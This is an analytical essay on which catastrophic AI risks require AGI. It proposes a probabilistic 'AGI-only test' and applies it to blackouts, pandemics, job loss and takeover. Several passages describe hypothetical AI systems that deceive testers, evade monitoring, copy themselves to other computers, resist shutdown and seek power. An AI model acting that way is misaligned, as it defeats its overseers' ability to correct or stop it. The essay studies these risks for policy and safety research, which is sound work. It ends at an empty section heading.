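# Which AI risks depend on artificial general intelligence, and how to test it

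## What it means for a risk to depend on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Writers on AI safety have connected it with many kinds of catastrophe, including engineered pandemics, crippling cyberattacks and human extinction. A risk depends on AGI if the catastrophe could not happen unless someone built AGI. Many of these risks probably don't depend on it, because simpler AI, some of it already in use, might be enough to cause the catastrophe. People disagree about which risks depend on AGI, and the disagreement affects what researchers work on and what legislators try to regulate.

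Suppose a utility uses a program to balance supply and demand across a regional electricity grid, and engineers trained the program only for that job. A heat wave pushes demand beyond anything in the training data, and the program misjudges the load and disconnects the wrong lines. The blackout spreads, and hospitals and water pumps lose power for days.

Now suppose an AI system has picked up goals its developers never intended. It behaves well during testing, copies itself onto computers in a dozen countries, and predicts what each government will try next, so nobody can shut it down.

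The grid failure does not need AGI. The program needs no ability outside managing electricity, and in this case it does even that poorly. The danger comes from where the utility put it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how bad a failure of human control could be. Two of them apply here: the importance of the equipment the system is connected to, and the actions it has permission to take. A badly written control program with no machine learning could cause the same blackout.

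Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is causing harm, would take a far more capable system. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could make it possible: carrying out long plans in spite of obstacles, deceiving people, inferring what they believe, recognising tests, evading monitoring, persuading, and self-copying. The system would have to combine several of these over long periods in the real world. These abilities make up a good part of what a capable person can do, but a system could have all of them and still fall short of the stricter definitions of AGI. It might be very bad at composing music or reading an X-ray, for example, and still be very hard to stop. Experts disagree about which combination or level of abilities loss of control would take.

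People can also lose control of AI passively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers scenarios in which people passively cede control as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine it. A government that has let software make its welfare decisions for twenty years, and has no staff left who know how to make them, may be unable to take the job back, even if the software cannot outwit anyone. So loss of control probably does depend on AGI, but only in scenarios where the system actively undermines human control.

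### Four kinds of AI

Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The label doesn't depend on skill, so a chess engine that beats every grandmaster is still narrow.

General-purpose AI performs many kinds of task. It includes large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the agents that companies build on them to write software or use a computer. Bengio and colleagues also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Most people would probably call that a narrow job, but scientists can adapt AlphaFold 3 to a variety of tasks.

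AGI is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the working definition of AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. METR also notes definitions based on money, such as a system that generates $100 billion in profits. These definitions do not all cover the same systems. A chatbot with enough subscribers could earn $100 billion without being able to do most office jobs, and it is hard to think of a catastrophe that would depend on whether it had earned that much.

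Superintelligence is AI vastly more capable than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so any superintelligence would count as AGI, but an AGI need not be superintelligent. The difference matters for the runaway system, which has to out-plan whole governments. A system only as capable as one good strategist might not manage that, although thousands of copies of it might. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. On this view, the danger comes from the gap in ability between the system and its overseers. That gap is small for AI that only just matches people, so the runaway scenario would need something more than AGI. It would still depend on AGI in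 the sense that matters here, because nobody can build a superintelligence without building an AGI.

### Where today's models fit

Much of the older literature divides AI into only two categories, narrow AI and AGI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts AGI with the AI systems of its day, which solved only narrow sets of tasks. That description was fair in 2018 but fits current systems poorly. The two categories are still in use, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to build AGI, describes both large language models and image recognition as narrow AI trained for a specific task.

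A language model can be called narrow in the sense that developers first train it on one task, predicting text, but the finished product translates, writes code, explains tax law and operates a web browser. Calling it narrow affects the argument about risk. The same paper reports a belief among experts that narrow AI is safer and much less likely to escape its guardrails, because it has narrower objectives in a more defined setting. That is a reasonable source of comfort about the grid program, but it offers very little reassurance about an agent with a browser, a credit card and an open-ended instruction.

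Most developers do not call these models AGI either, though OpenAI has come close. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on that model as the moment AGI arrived. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term.

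The outside evidence is impressive but doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Astra scored 99.9% with provider-specific software scaffolding and 62.7% with the standard set-up. Greg Kamradt, who runs the foundation behind the benchmark, called the model meaningful progress but said the foundation was not claiming it is AGI.

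If Brockman is right, AGI already exists, so it can't be contrasted with "simpler AI that already exists". A similar problem arises under the five-level scheme for AGI that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, because METR notes that ChatGPT and Gemini are at its lowest level, "Emerging". Anyone who wants to sort risks by their dependence on AGI therefore has to choose a definition first and keep to it. However, both *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argue that AGI is the wrong category for spotting dangerous systems.

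A scenario that today's language models could cause does not require AGI, under any definition of AGI that excludes them, even though it may require much more than narrow AI.

### The AGI-only test

A scenario counts as an AGI risk only if it could not happen without AGI. This test excludes the grid failure and includes the runaway system if nothing short of AGI could do what that system does. More formal versions of the test must define "could not happen" and specify which world without AGI serves as the comparison.

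The test does not seem to have a founding paper. Writers apply it in passing, usually without naming it. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, applies it unusually bluntly. It puts loss of control among the risks that rely on AGI, and novel bioweapons, large-scale cyberattacks and help for amateurs building a dirty bomb among those that don't, because expertise in one dangerous domain is enough for them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses the same idea less openly. It separates two routes to human extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI that pursues goals against human interests, and observes that they rest on different assumptions about what AI can do.

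One reason to test whether a risk depends on AGI is to decide what a study of AGI should cover. Without some rule, a study of AGI risk could end up covering everything that can go wrong with computers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers significant harms associated with AGI, including people misusing dangerous capabilities. Some of that misuse would be possible with less capable systems, so a strict AGI-only test would give a shorter list than DeepMind's. A shorter list may suit some purposes, but a company that intends to build AGI has to deal with every harm its system might cause, including those a weaker system could also cause.

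Whether a risk depends on AGI also matters for research funding. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several credible, independent catastrophic risks, and that solving technical alignment and applying the solution to every frontier system would remove only one of them, takeover by misaligned AGI. Catastrophic misuse would remain. A funder who thinks all the serious risks depend on AGI will therefore spend money differently from one who thinks only half of them do.

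Public bodies face the same choice with smaller budgets. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The American list looks much like Transformer's list of dangers that do not need AGI. The paper finds loss of control from agentic general-purpose AI only weakly plausible, but still recommends monitoring the abilities that would make it possible.

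Whether a risk depends on AGI also matters for regulation. If a risk arises only with AGI, rules for today's AI may miss it, and legislators may need new ones. Regulators can define a law's scope by application, but that works badly for AGI, which has no particular application. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) concludes that risk-based rules could plausibly extend to AGI if they referred to capabilities.

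*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control as a risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. So a code for models already on the market includes a risk that Transformer treats as specific to AGI. Its drafters either thought the risk could arrive before AGI or saw no reason to wait until they knew whether it could.

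### Four claims that sound alike

"This is an AGI risk" can mean at least four things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Dependence on AGI can mean that AGI is necessary for the catastrophe to happen. Of the four meanings, the AGI-only test concerns only this one. One credible route to the same catastrophe through simpler AI is enough to refute the claim that AGI is necessary.

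Saying that a risk depends on AGI can mean that AGI is sufficient for it, so that building AGI would lead to the catastrophe. This is a much stronger claim about the future than saying AGI is necessary, and few people need to make it. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control requires an AI system with the capabilities to cause it, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. An AGI without the propensity or the opportunity would not cause loss of control. So a sceptic who shows that AGI could turn out harmless has refuted sufficiency but not necessity. It is also a mistake to infer sufficiency from necessity, since a scenario that passes the AGI-only test may still be extremely unlikely.

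A third meaning is that AGI makes the risk worse, as in the usual example of biological weapons. METR expects that AGI could significantly lower the barriers to making them by giving expert guidance and speeding up dangerous research. But METR also cites a 2024 OpenAI result in which a model's written plans for chemical and biological weapons beat experts' plans in 72% of comparisons. Making a weapon takes much more than a plan, and it is uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still holds people back. Even so, the risk has begun to grow before AGI, as METR defines it.

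METR writes that all its AGI scenarios, including loss of control, "could emerge from pre-AGI systems to lesser degrees". Transformer classifies loss of control as a risk that requires AGI, while METR classifies it as one that AGI makes worse. They disagree partly about facts and partly about whether a smaller loss of control, such as a rogue agent that takes a company a month to remove from its servers, is a milder form of the same risk or a different risk.

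In the weakest sense, a risk depends on AGI if AGI is involved. *When tomorrow comes*, by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, describes an imagined future combat drone system run by AGI and identifies five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. The risks from super-intelligence presumably need a very capable machine. Sub-optimal performance involves AGI only because the scenario assumes it, since a drone with an ordinary autopilot can also fly badly or hit the wrong target.

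Much the same group of researchers produced the closest thing to a published AGI filter. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature, excluding articles that dealt only with AI or narrow AI and keeping those on systems with human-level intelligence and above. From 136 search results and a search of bibliographies, it selected 16 articles. Because the filter selects articles by subject, it includes any harm discussed under the heading of AGI, whether or not the harm requires AGI. Only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do, and without such a description nobody can tell whether a simpler system could do it instead.

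One of those three was a survey about the effects people expected AGI to have on self-driving cars, smart homes and 12 professions, including translation. Transformer reports that the language abilities of AI systems well short of AGI have since upended the job market for translators. Their loss of work was an AGI-related risk, in the sense that researchers studied it as one and AGI could have caused it, but it was never an AGI-only risk.

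## How to state the test and apply it to a scenario

Translators have lost work to systems well short of AGI, so that harm fails the AGI-only test however the test is worded. Catastrophes that have not happened yet are harder to classify because "could not happen without AGI" has at least four reasonable meanings. For example, a cyberattack that cuts off a large country's electricity for a month could pass the test under one meaning and fail it under another.

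### Four versions of the test

On the strict version, a scenario passes only if the harm is impossible without AGI. The month-long blackout fails because several thousand skilled hackers could in principle cause it, however unlikely it is that anyone would assemble them. Nearly everything else fails too, even human extinction, because a large enough asteroid would cause it. Meta uses a similar test for single models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that a model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model, though it is unclear how Meta determines this in practice.

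On the feasibility version, a scenario passes if no actor could cause the harm without AGI at a realistic cost. This is closer to what most people mean, and it resembles OpenAI's criterion that a risk be "net new". The answer depends on the actor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the Stuxnet worm reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant in 2010, probably without any help from modern AI. So an actor with a lot of money and patience could already wreck machinery with software. But this is little evidence that one amateur could do the same, or that anyone could disable a whole country's grid.

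Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sort cyberattackers with a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Attackers at the top of the scale might be able to cause the blackout even if those at the bottom can't. If the claim is that *no* actor could cause it without AGI, only the top level matters. The claim that AGI would let amateurs cause it is about who can do the harm rather than whether anyone can, so it has to be tested against what amateurs could do without AGI.

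Under the probability version of the test, a scenario passes if AGI accounts for most of the chance that the harm happens. For example, a blackout would pass if it was possible but very unlikely before AGI and fairly likely afterwards.

The scale version concerns the size of the harm. Hackers might black out one city without AGI, but blacking out a hundred countries on the same day might require a system that can attack thousands of different networks at once. This is the probability version with a higher threshold for what counts as the harm. Suppose the chance of a city-sized blackout is 20% without AGI and 22% with it, and the chance of a hundred-country blackout is 0.01% without AGI and 0.5% with it. AGI then accounts for about 9% of the risk of the small blackout and 98% of the risk of the large one. (These numbers are invented, as are all the probabilities below that have no source.)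 Anyone who claims that only AGI could cause such a large harm therefore needs to specify the size.

### The probability version in symbols

Let p1 be the chance of the harm in a world with AGI, and p0 its chance in a world without AGI, over the same period. Then:

added risk = p1 − p0

share due to AGI = (p1 − p0) / p1

If p0 is 1% and p1 is 4%, AGI adds 3 percentage points and accounts for 75% of the chance. The scenario fails the strict version of the test because p0 is not zero, but it passes a version that only requires AGI to account for more than half. If p0 is 0.1% instead, AGI's share rises to 97.5%, but the scenario still fails the strict version. The strict version excludes so much because any chance of the harm without AGI, even one in a billion, is enough for a scenario to fail.

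A harm can have a large share but a small added risk, or the reverse. If AGI raises the likelihood of a harm from 0.001% to 0.004%, the share is also 75%, although AGI has added almost no risk. If AGI raises it from 30% to 40%, the share is only 25%, so the harm fails the "more than half" version of the test even though AGI has made it 10 percentage points more likely. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should probably care more about the added risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses added risk to describe limits that companies could set, such as a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a fixed number of percentage points.

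Epidemiologists use the same share, often called the "attributable fraction", to estimate how much of the disease among exposed people is due to the exposure. But the share may not measure causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), defined the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Here, it is the probability that a catastrophe that happened in a world with AGI would not have happened without AGI. Pearl proved that the share equals this probability if the cause never prevents the effect and no third factor influences both.

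An example with 1,000 possible worlds shows why prevention matters. With AGI, 40 of the worlds suffer the catastrophe if p1 = 4%. If AGI were removed from the same worlds and nothing else changed, 10 would suffer it at p0 = 1%. If AGI never prevents the catastrophe, those 10 are all among the 40, and the other 30, or 75% of the 40, suffered it because of AGI.

But AGI might also prevent some catastrophes. For example, it might speed up vaccines enough to prevent a pandemic in all 10 worlds that would have had one without AGI. All 40 worlds that have a pandemic with AGI would then have avoided one without it, so the probability of necessity is 100%, even though p1 and p0 haven't changed. Tian and Pearl (2000) show in *Probabilities of causation* that if the cause can prevent the effect, the share is only a lower bound. In this example, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 75%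 to 100%.

A third factor can cause the opposite error. Rivalry between great powers might lead governments to build AGI and also make a catastrophic war more likely. The worlds that get AGI would then be more dangerous even without it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 4% in worlds with AGI and 1% in worlds that never build it, but the worlds with AGI would have had a 2% chance without it. Comparing 4% with 1% gives a share of 75%. If AGI prevents no catastrophes, the correct share is 50%. Tian and Pearl give a correction term for this, but using it requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the AGI worlds if nobody had built AGI.

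The "more than half" cut-off resembles one used in law. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk, meaning that exposure accounted for more than half of the risk among those exposed. They consider this a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard because, if nothing else drives both exposure and injury, the probability of necessity must be above 50% when the risk more than doubles.

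AGI can be necessary for a catastrophe without being likely to cause one. Pearl also defines a probability of sufficiency, the chance that the cause would have produced the effect in a case where neither occurred. Under the same two conditions it equals (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0), which is about 3% in the first example. Pearl illustrates the difference with a person shot dead from 1,000 metres. Shots from that distance hardly ever hit, but the victim would not have died without this one. Necessity also doesn't show which cause is to blame. Pearl points out that a fire would not have broken out without oxygen in the room, and by the same reasoning almost every AI catastrophe would pass a test of whether it depends on electricity.

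The test's weak point is estimating p0 and p1. Climate scientists use the same two symbols for extreme weather, and they can estimate both by running climate models with and without human emissions. They typically have only 10 to 100 runs of each kind, which Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, consider far too few for rare events. Nobody has a comparable model of a world with AGI. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still so unreliable that companies should rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

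So p0 and p1 for an AGI catastrophe are judgments, and a share of "75%" calculated from them deserves little weight. Writing down the two probabilities is still useful because it separates sceptics who think AGI is not dangerous in this way (p1 close to zero) from those who think the catastrophe does not require AGI (p0 nearly as high as p1).

### The baseline

A world "without AGI" could be a world with no AI at all, a world with the tools of 2023, or the world as it is now. The same harm can pass the test with one of these baselines and fail it with another. In the table, the chance of the harm with AGI is always 4%.

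| World without AGI | Chance of the harm (p0) | Added by AGI | Share due to AGI | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2% | 3.8 points | 95% | Yes |
| Tools of 2023 | 0.5% | 3.5 points | 87.5% | Yes |
| Today's AI | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 37.5% | No |

AGI is equally dangerous in all three rows. The verdict changes in the last row because the world without AGI has become more dangerous. A risk can therefore stop being an AGI risk without becoming less serious, simply because narrower systems have caught up.

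AI companies have the same problem when they judge a new model's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the available models that enable the most risk, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Williams and colleagues list other baselines, including human performance and the company's own previous model.

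*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it because the baseline for each comparison is the last model. The AGI-only test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the chance of the harm climbs from 0.2% to 4% in ten equal steps, and the tenth step is AGI. Compared with the system just before it, AGI adds less than a tenth of the total chance. If AI improves smoothly, almost nothing will look like an AGI risk by the time AGI arrives, even if general ability drove the danger all along.

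Loss of control has the opposite problem. In their risk models, Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without large language models and then estimate how much those models add, but they note that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. People can't lose control of an AI system that doesn't exist, so a no-AI baseline makes p0 zero by construction. Every loss-of-control scenario then passes even the strict version of the test, including one in which the runaway system is not very intelligent, so the comparison is informative only if the baseline includes AI.

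The baseline depends on the claim. Today's AI is the baseline for testing whether "simple AI that already exists" could cause a harm, and the result needs a date because it can change as AI improves. The claim that nothing short of AGI could ever cause the harm is stronger. Its baseline is the most capable system short of AGI, which nobody has built or can measure.

Whatever its date, a baseline should include defences as well as threats. For example, a fraudulent email written by AGI would still have to get past a spam filter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns models that developers release for others to run, sets out the existing risk and defences before considering what a model adds. Even for models that people can download and test today, most current evaluations don't systematically compare the models with existing tools, according to *Frontier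 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### The description of the harm

"Millions die in a pandemic" fails the strict version of the test because influenza killed millions in 1918, without AGI. "A misaligned AGI releases a pathogen" passes. Neither verdict requires any knowledge of biology or AI. The second scenario passes only because its description includes AGI, in the same way that "a left-handed biologist releases a pathogen" depends on left-handed biologists.

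Serious work also sometimes assumes the answer in its description of the scenario. Chin describes sudden loss of control as a chain of events in which an AI with superintelligent capabilities creates bioweapons and builds drones, ending in human extinction. That is a reasonable description of what people fear, but it is useless as an input to the AGI-only test because it starts by assuming superintelligence. To apply the test, the tester has to replace the superintelligent AI with "an AI system" and ask how capable that system must be for the rest to follow. Chin also observes that arguments for this scenario typically don't spell out the physical steps to catastrophe, so a tester has little to check.

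A better description falls between the two pandemic examples: "A newly engineered pathogen kills more than ten million people within two years." It excludes natural outbreaks without specifying AGI or anyone else as the cause, so whether the scenario depends on AGI is an open question.

The size and time limits used to define an event can decide the result. Hannart and colleagues show this with the European heatwave of 2003. They take an illustrative yearly chance of such a summer of 0.08% without human carbon dioxide emissions and 0.8% with them. For the single year 2003, the probability that emissions were necessary is 0.9 and the probability that they were sufficient is 0.0072. They then redefine the event as at least one such heatwave in 200 years, keeping the yearly chances fixed for simplicity, and both probabilities become about 0.8.

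The same thing would happen with AGI. If the 1% and 4% from the earlier example are constant yearly chances, AGI accounts for 75% of the risk in any one year. Over 50 years the chances become about 39% and 87%, and AGI's share falls to 55%. Over a century they are about 63% and 98%, and the share is 36%. The share falls because, given enough time, the catastrophe would probably happen even without AGI. So two people could agree on every yearly number but disagree about whether this is an AGI risk, because one is thinking about the next decade and the other about the next century.

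### Working through a scenario

With those choices made, the test becomes a matter of going through the pathway, the chain of steps that leads from an AI system to the harm:

1. Write the harm as an outcome, with a size and a time limit, and leave AGI out of the wording.
2. Choose a definition of AGI and a baseline, and date the baseline.
3. Work backwards from the harm to the steps that must come before it. Drop any step the harm could do without.
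4. Name the ability that each step needs. Some steps need none.
5. For each ability, consider whether a narrow system could supply it, or a group of narrow systems, or a general-purpose system short of AGI, or people with ordinary tools.
6. See which steps remain. If none do, the harm does not depend on AGI. If some do, look for another route to the same harm that avoids them.

People applying the test can easily forget to look for other routes to the same harm. If a pathway contains a step that only AGI could take, that pathway depends on AGI, but the harm might not. This is a good reason to work backwards from the harm. Murray and colleagues describe fault tree analysis, an established engineering method that starts from the unwanted outcome and identifies all the combinations of causes that could lead to it. Working forwards from a particular AI system tends to reveal only the routes that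 go through that system.

The probability version of the test assigns a probability to each step. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of 50%, 4% and 50% without AGI, which multiply to 1%. If AGI raises only the middle step, to 16%, the total becomes 4%, so 75% of the risk depends on AGI, all of it through that step. The strict version requires the chance of harm without AGI to be zero. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so every possible route to the harm must contain a step that is impossible without AGI.

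Murray and colleagues get their numbers from past attacks and from experts. They set a baseline for each step, then choose a benchmark. They might ask, for instance, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a piece of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Repeating this for about five levels of difficulty gives a curve relating the AI's ability to the chance of success, which is more informative than two numbers. A curve that stays flat and jumps near the top would support the claim that the risk depends on AGI. A steady rise would suggest that the danger doesn't begin at any particular level of ability.

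Unfortunately, the evidence is weakest at the top of the curve. The method uses benchmarks that the best current models are still far from completing, but nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI, so the AGI end of the curve is an extrapolation. The researchers checked their experts once, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity reviewer was to assess. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging for cybersecurity, which has a long record of real attacks, but the result comes from one person and tells us very little about how well experts can judge a step that no machine has ever taken.

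The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the pathway. Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert could estimate it, and stop where more detail would add more error than it removes. They warn that very detailed models leave out real possibilities, and that if experts picture different mechanisms for each small step, their combined estimate may not match any coherent scenario.

In the AGI-only test, overlooking a route to the harm that doesn't need AGI makes the harm look more dependent on AGI than it is. Checking each small step in isolation has the opposite effect, because somebody or something also has to choose the plan, pass results from one step to the next and start again when a step fails. A chess program, a translation program and a route planner can each do their own job well without being able to run a campaign together. It therefore helps to list coordination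 as a separate step.

Including coordination on the list makes the question about groups of narrow systems harder to answer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is AGI. In their example of producing a financial report, one agent runs the project, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another writes code to analyse the trends. No single agent could produce the report. They would call such a network a "patchwork AGI" if it could do the same across enough kinds of work. So a tester who concludes that a scenario doesn't require AGI, because a thousand cooperating narrow systems could carry it out, may have described an AGI.

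Networks that include people are harder still to classify, since almost any group of machines looks generally intelligent if clever people fill its gaps. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking at who is in charge. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow tasks, the network still counts as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This suggests that a step should count as within reach of people with tools if people choose the goal and direct the tools, and that the network should count as AGI if it runs itself across many kinds of task.

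Groups of narrow systems can also do damage without any combined skill. Chin cites the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when one large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms briefly erased almost $1 trillion from the US stock market. The algorithms had no plan and were not AGI.

### An example: gradual loss of control

Chin maps six kinds of catastrophic risk from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. The paper doesn't assign probabilities, so it can't settle the probability version of the test, but the chains are clear enough to apply the procedure to. The most instructive chain is gradual loss of control, which begins with AIs that have general capabilities. Organisations adopt these AIs widely, the AIs displace people from economically viable jobs, people can no longer afford what they need to survive, and humans eventually lose their autonomy.

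Suppose the harm is "most working-age people permanently lose the ability to earn a living within 30 years" and the baseline is today's AI. Adoption requires AI to be cheap and good enough, and employers to want it. Whether unemployment leads to destitution depends on taxes, welfare and who owns the companies, not on what AI can do. A government could prevent destitution even with AGI in every office, or fail to prevent it when the software is much simpler. That leaves displacement as the step that could depend on AGI.

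A narrow system can displace people from one occupation, and today's general-purpose models can probably affect many. But displaced people usually look for other work, so permanent displacement requires AI that can also do the jobs they would move into, including jobs that do not exist yet. In principle, human managers could direct separate narrow systems that together do all these jobs, so the scenario fails the strict version of the test. The case for AGI is stronger at a realistic cost, because someone would have to build and maintain a system for every occupation, including each new one, and an AI that learns new work as readily as people do would be much cheaper. However, a general-purpose system that was good at most jobs and very bad at a few might still be enough, and it would not meet every definition of AGI.

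Whether the scenario needs AGI also depends on the size of the harm. If the threshold were displacing a tenth of workers, it would probably not need AGI. If the threshold is "most working-age people", it probably does, though this depends on how AGI is defined. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AI that displaced most people by being better at their jobs would come close to being AGI by definition. Under METR's definition, which leaves out physical work, AGI could arrive and plumbers and nurses would still have plenty to do, so the scenario would also need capable robots.

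Other chains in the same paper are quicker to sort. The biological chain starts with a specialised biological design tool, so if the rest of the chain is sound, it does not need AGI. The environmental chain starts with energy-hungry data centres, and the capabilities of the computers inside them hardly matter, except through their effect on demand. In the geopolitical chain, a race to develop AI raises tension between states, and a small trigger turns the tension into war. The race may be for AGI, but the war requires only that governments believe a rival is about to build it. War could break out without anyone ever building AGI, so this chain fails the test.

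## The case that some catastrophes need AGI

A takeover, in which AI systems take power from people and keep it, is the scenario most likely to pass the AGI-only test. Engineers or regulators can end a blackout or a market crash because nothing is working against them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) draws a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system with its own objectives might try to spread, and it might be cleverer than the people who want to stop it.

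### Why a takeover might need general ability

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off. So a system that plans ahead has a reason to seek all three, even if its goal is only to keep warehouses full. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed versions of this idea, and Carlsmith builds on them.

Carlsmith lists things that could help a system get power, including secrecy, hacking, money, computers, automated factories, human workers, political influence and new technology. He gives the list partly to show that many power-seeking systems would fail to get power. The argument that getting power would require AGI depends on how many of these things a system would need at once.

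Suppose the warehouse system tries to make sure that nobody can ever turn it off. It copies itself to rented computers and trades to pay for them. Trading requires a bank account and a company that looks real, and the company has to file taxes and answer letters from regulators. A mistake in any of this could expose the rest, so a program that was excellent at trading but couldn't handle taxes would soon fail.

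The system would also need human cooperation or a substitute for it. Human dictators need soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse orders. An AI system trying to disempower everybody would still need someone or something to run the power stations and make replacement chips. It might pay, persuade or threaten people to do this. To manage entirely without them, it would have to do nearly all their work, and AI that can do nearly all human work is AGI by most definitions.

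Finally, people would fight back, and they could target the system's weaknesses. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster, but it can't stop one from unplugging it. If a system is superhuman at hacking but hopeless at politics, its opponents can beat it at politics. Weaknesses that hardly matter in ordinary work matter a great deal when an opponent is looking for them. This is probably the best reason to think that excellence in one domain would not be enough for a takeover.

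Some people who worry about AGI compare it to a new species. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes full AGI as "adding a new species of intelligence to Earth". Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their future depends on what people do. The usual explanation is that people are better at planning, learning and cooperating, which are general abilities. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

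### A lower bar than AGI

Carlsmith's own argument does not require AGI. It has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it, and the deadline for all of them is 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power.
2. Companies, governments or others have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
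4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than about $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

He put the chance of the first step at about 65% and the chance of all six at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate for all six to more than 10%.

The systems in the first step need three properties. They must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They must make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And they must have "strategic awareness", meaning they can use that model to predict, roughly as accurately as a person could, what would happen if they gained power or resisted a shutdown. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans ahead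 but has no strategic awareness, because it models only a Go board.

Carlsmith writes that none of this requires AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. He deliberately set a low capability threshold, and he admits that some systems above it might not be very threatening. He says he has yet to hear of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a different threshold, AI that performs "many important tasks at or above human level". This requires more breadth than Carlsmith's threshold but less skill at each task. A system could meet either threshold and still be unable to do most jobs.

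Carlsmith thinks that an AI system skilled at one kind of science, but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. Some specialized systems might still be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. His examples include one that hacks into computers and copies itself, one that designs a new virus, and one that controls automated weapons.

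These two opinions are compatible, because causing a disaster is easier than taking power and keeping it. An AI that specialized in virology might kill a very large number of people, but the survivors would still be in charge. A virus that killed everybody would remove that obstacle. The AI would then need a wide range of skills to keep its own electricity running, but only if it aimed to survive. So the case that AGI is necessary is stronger for a takeover than for extinction.

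### Applying the test to a takeover

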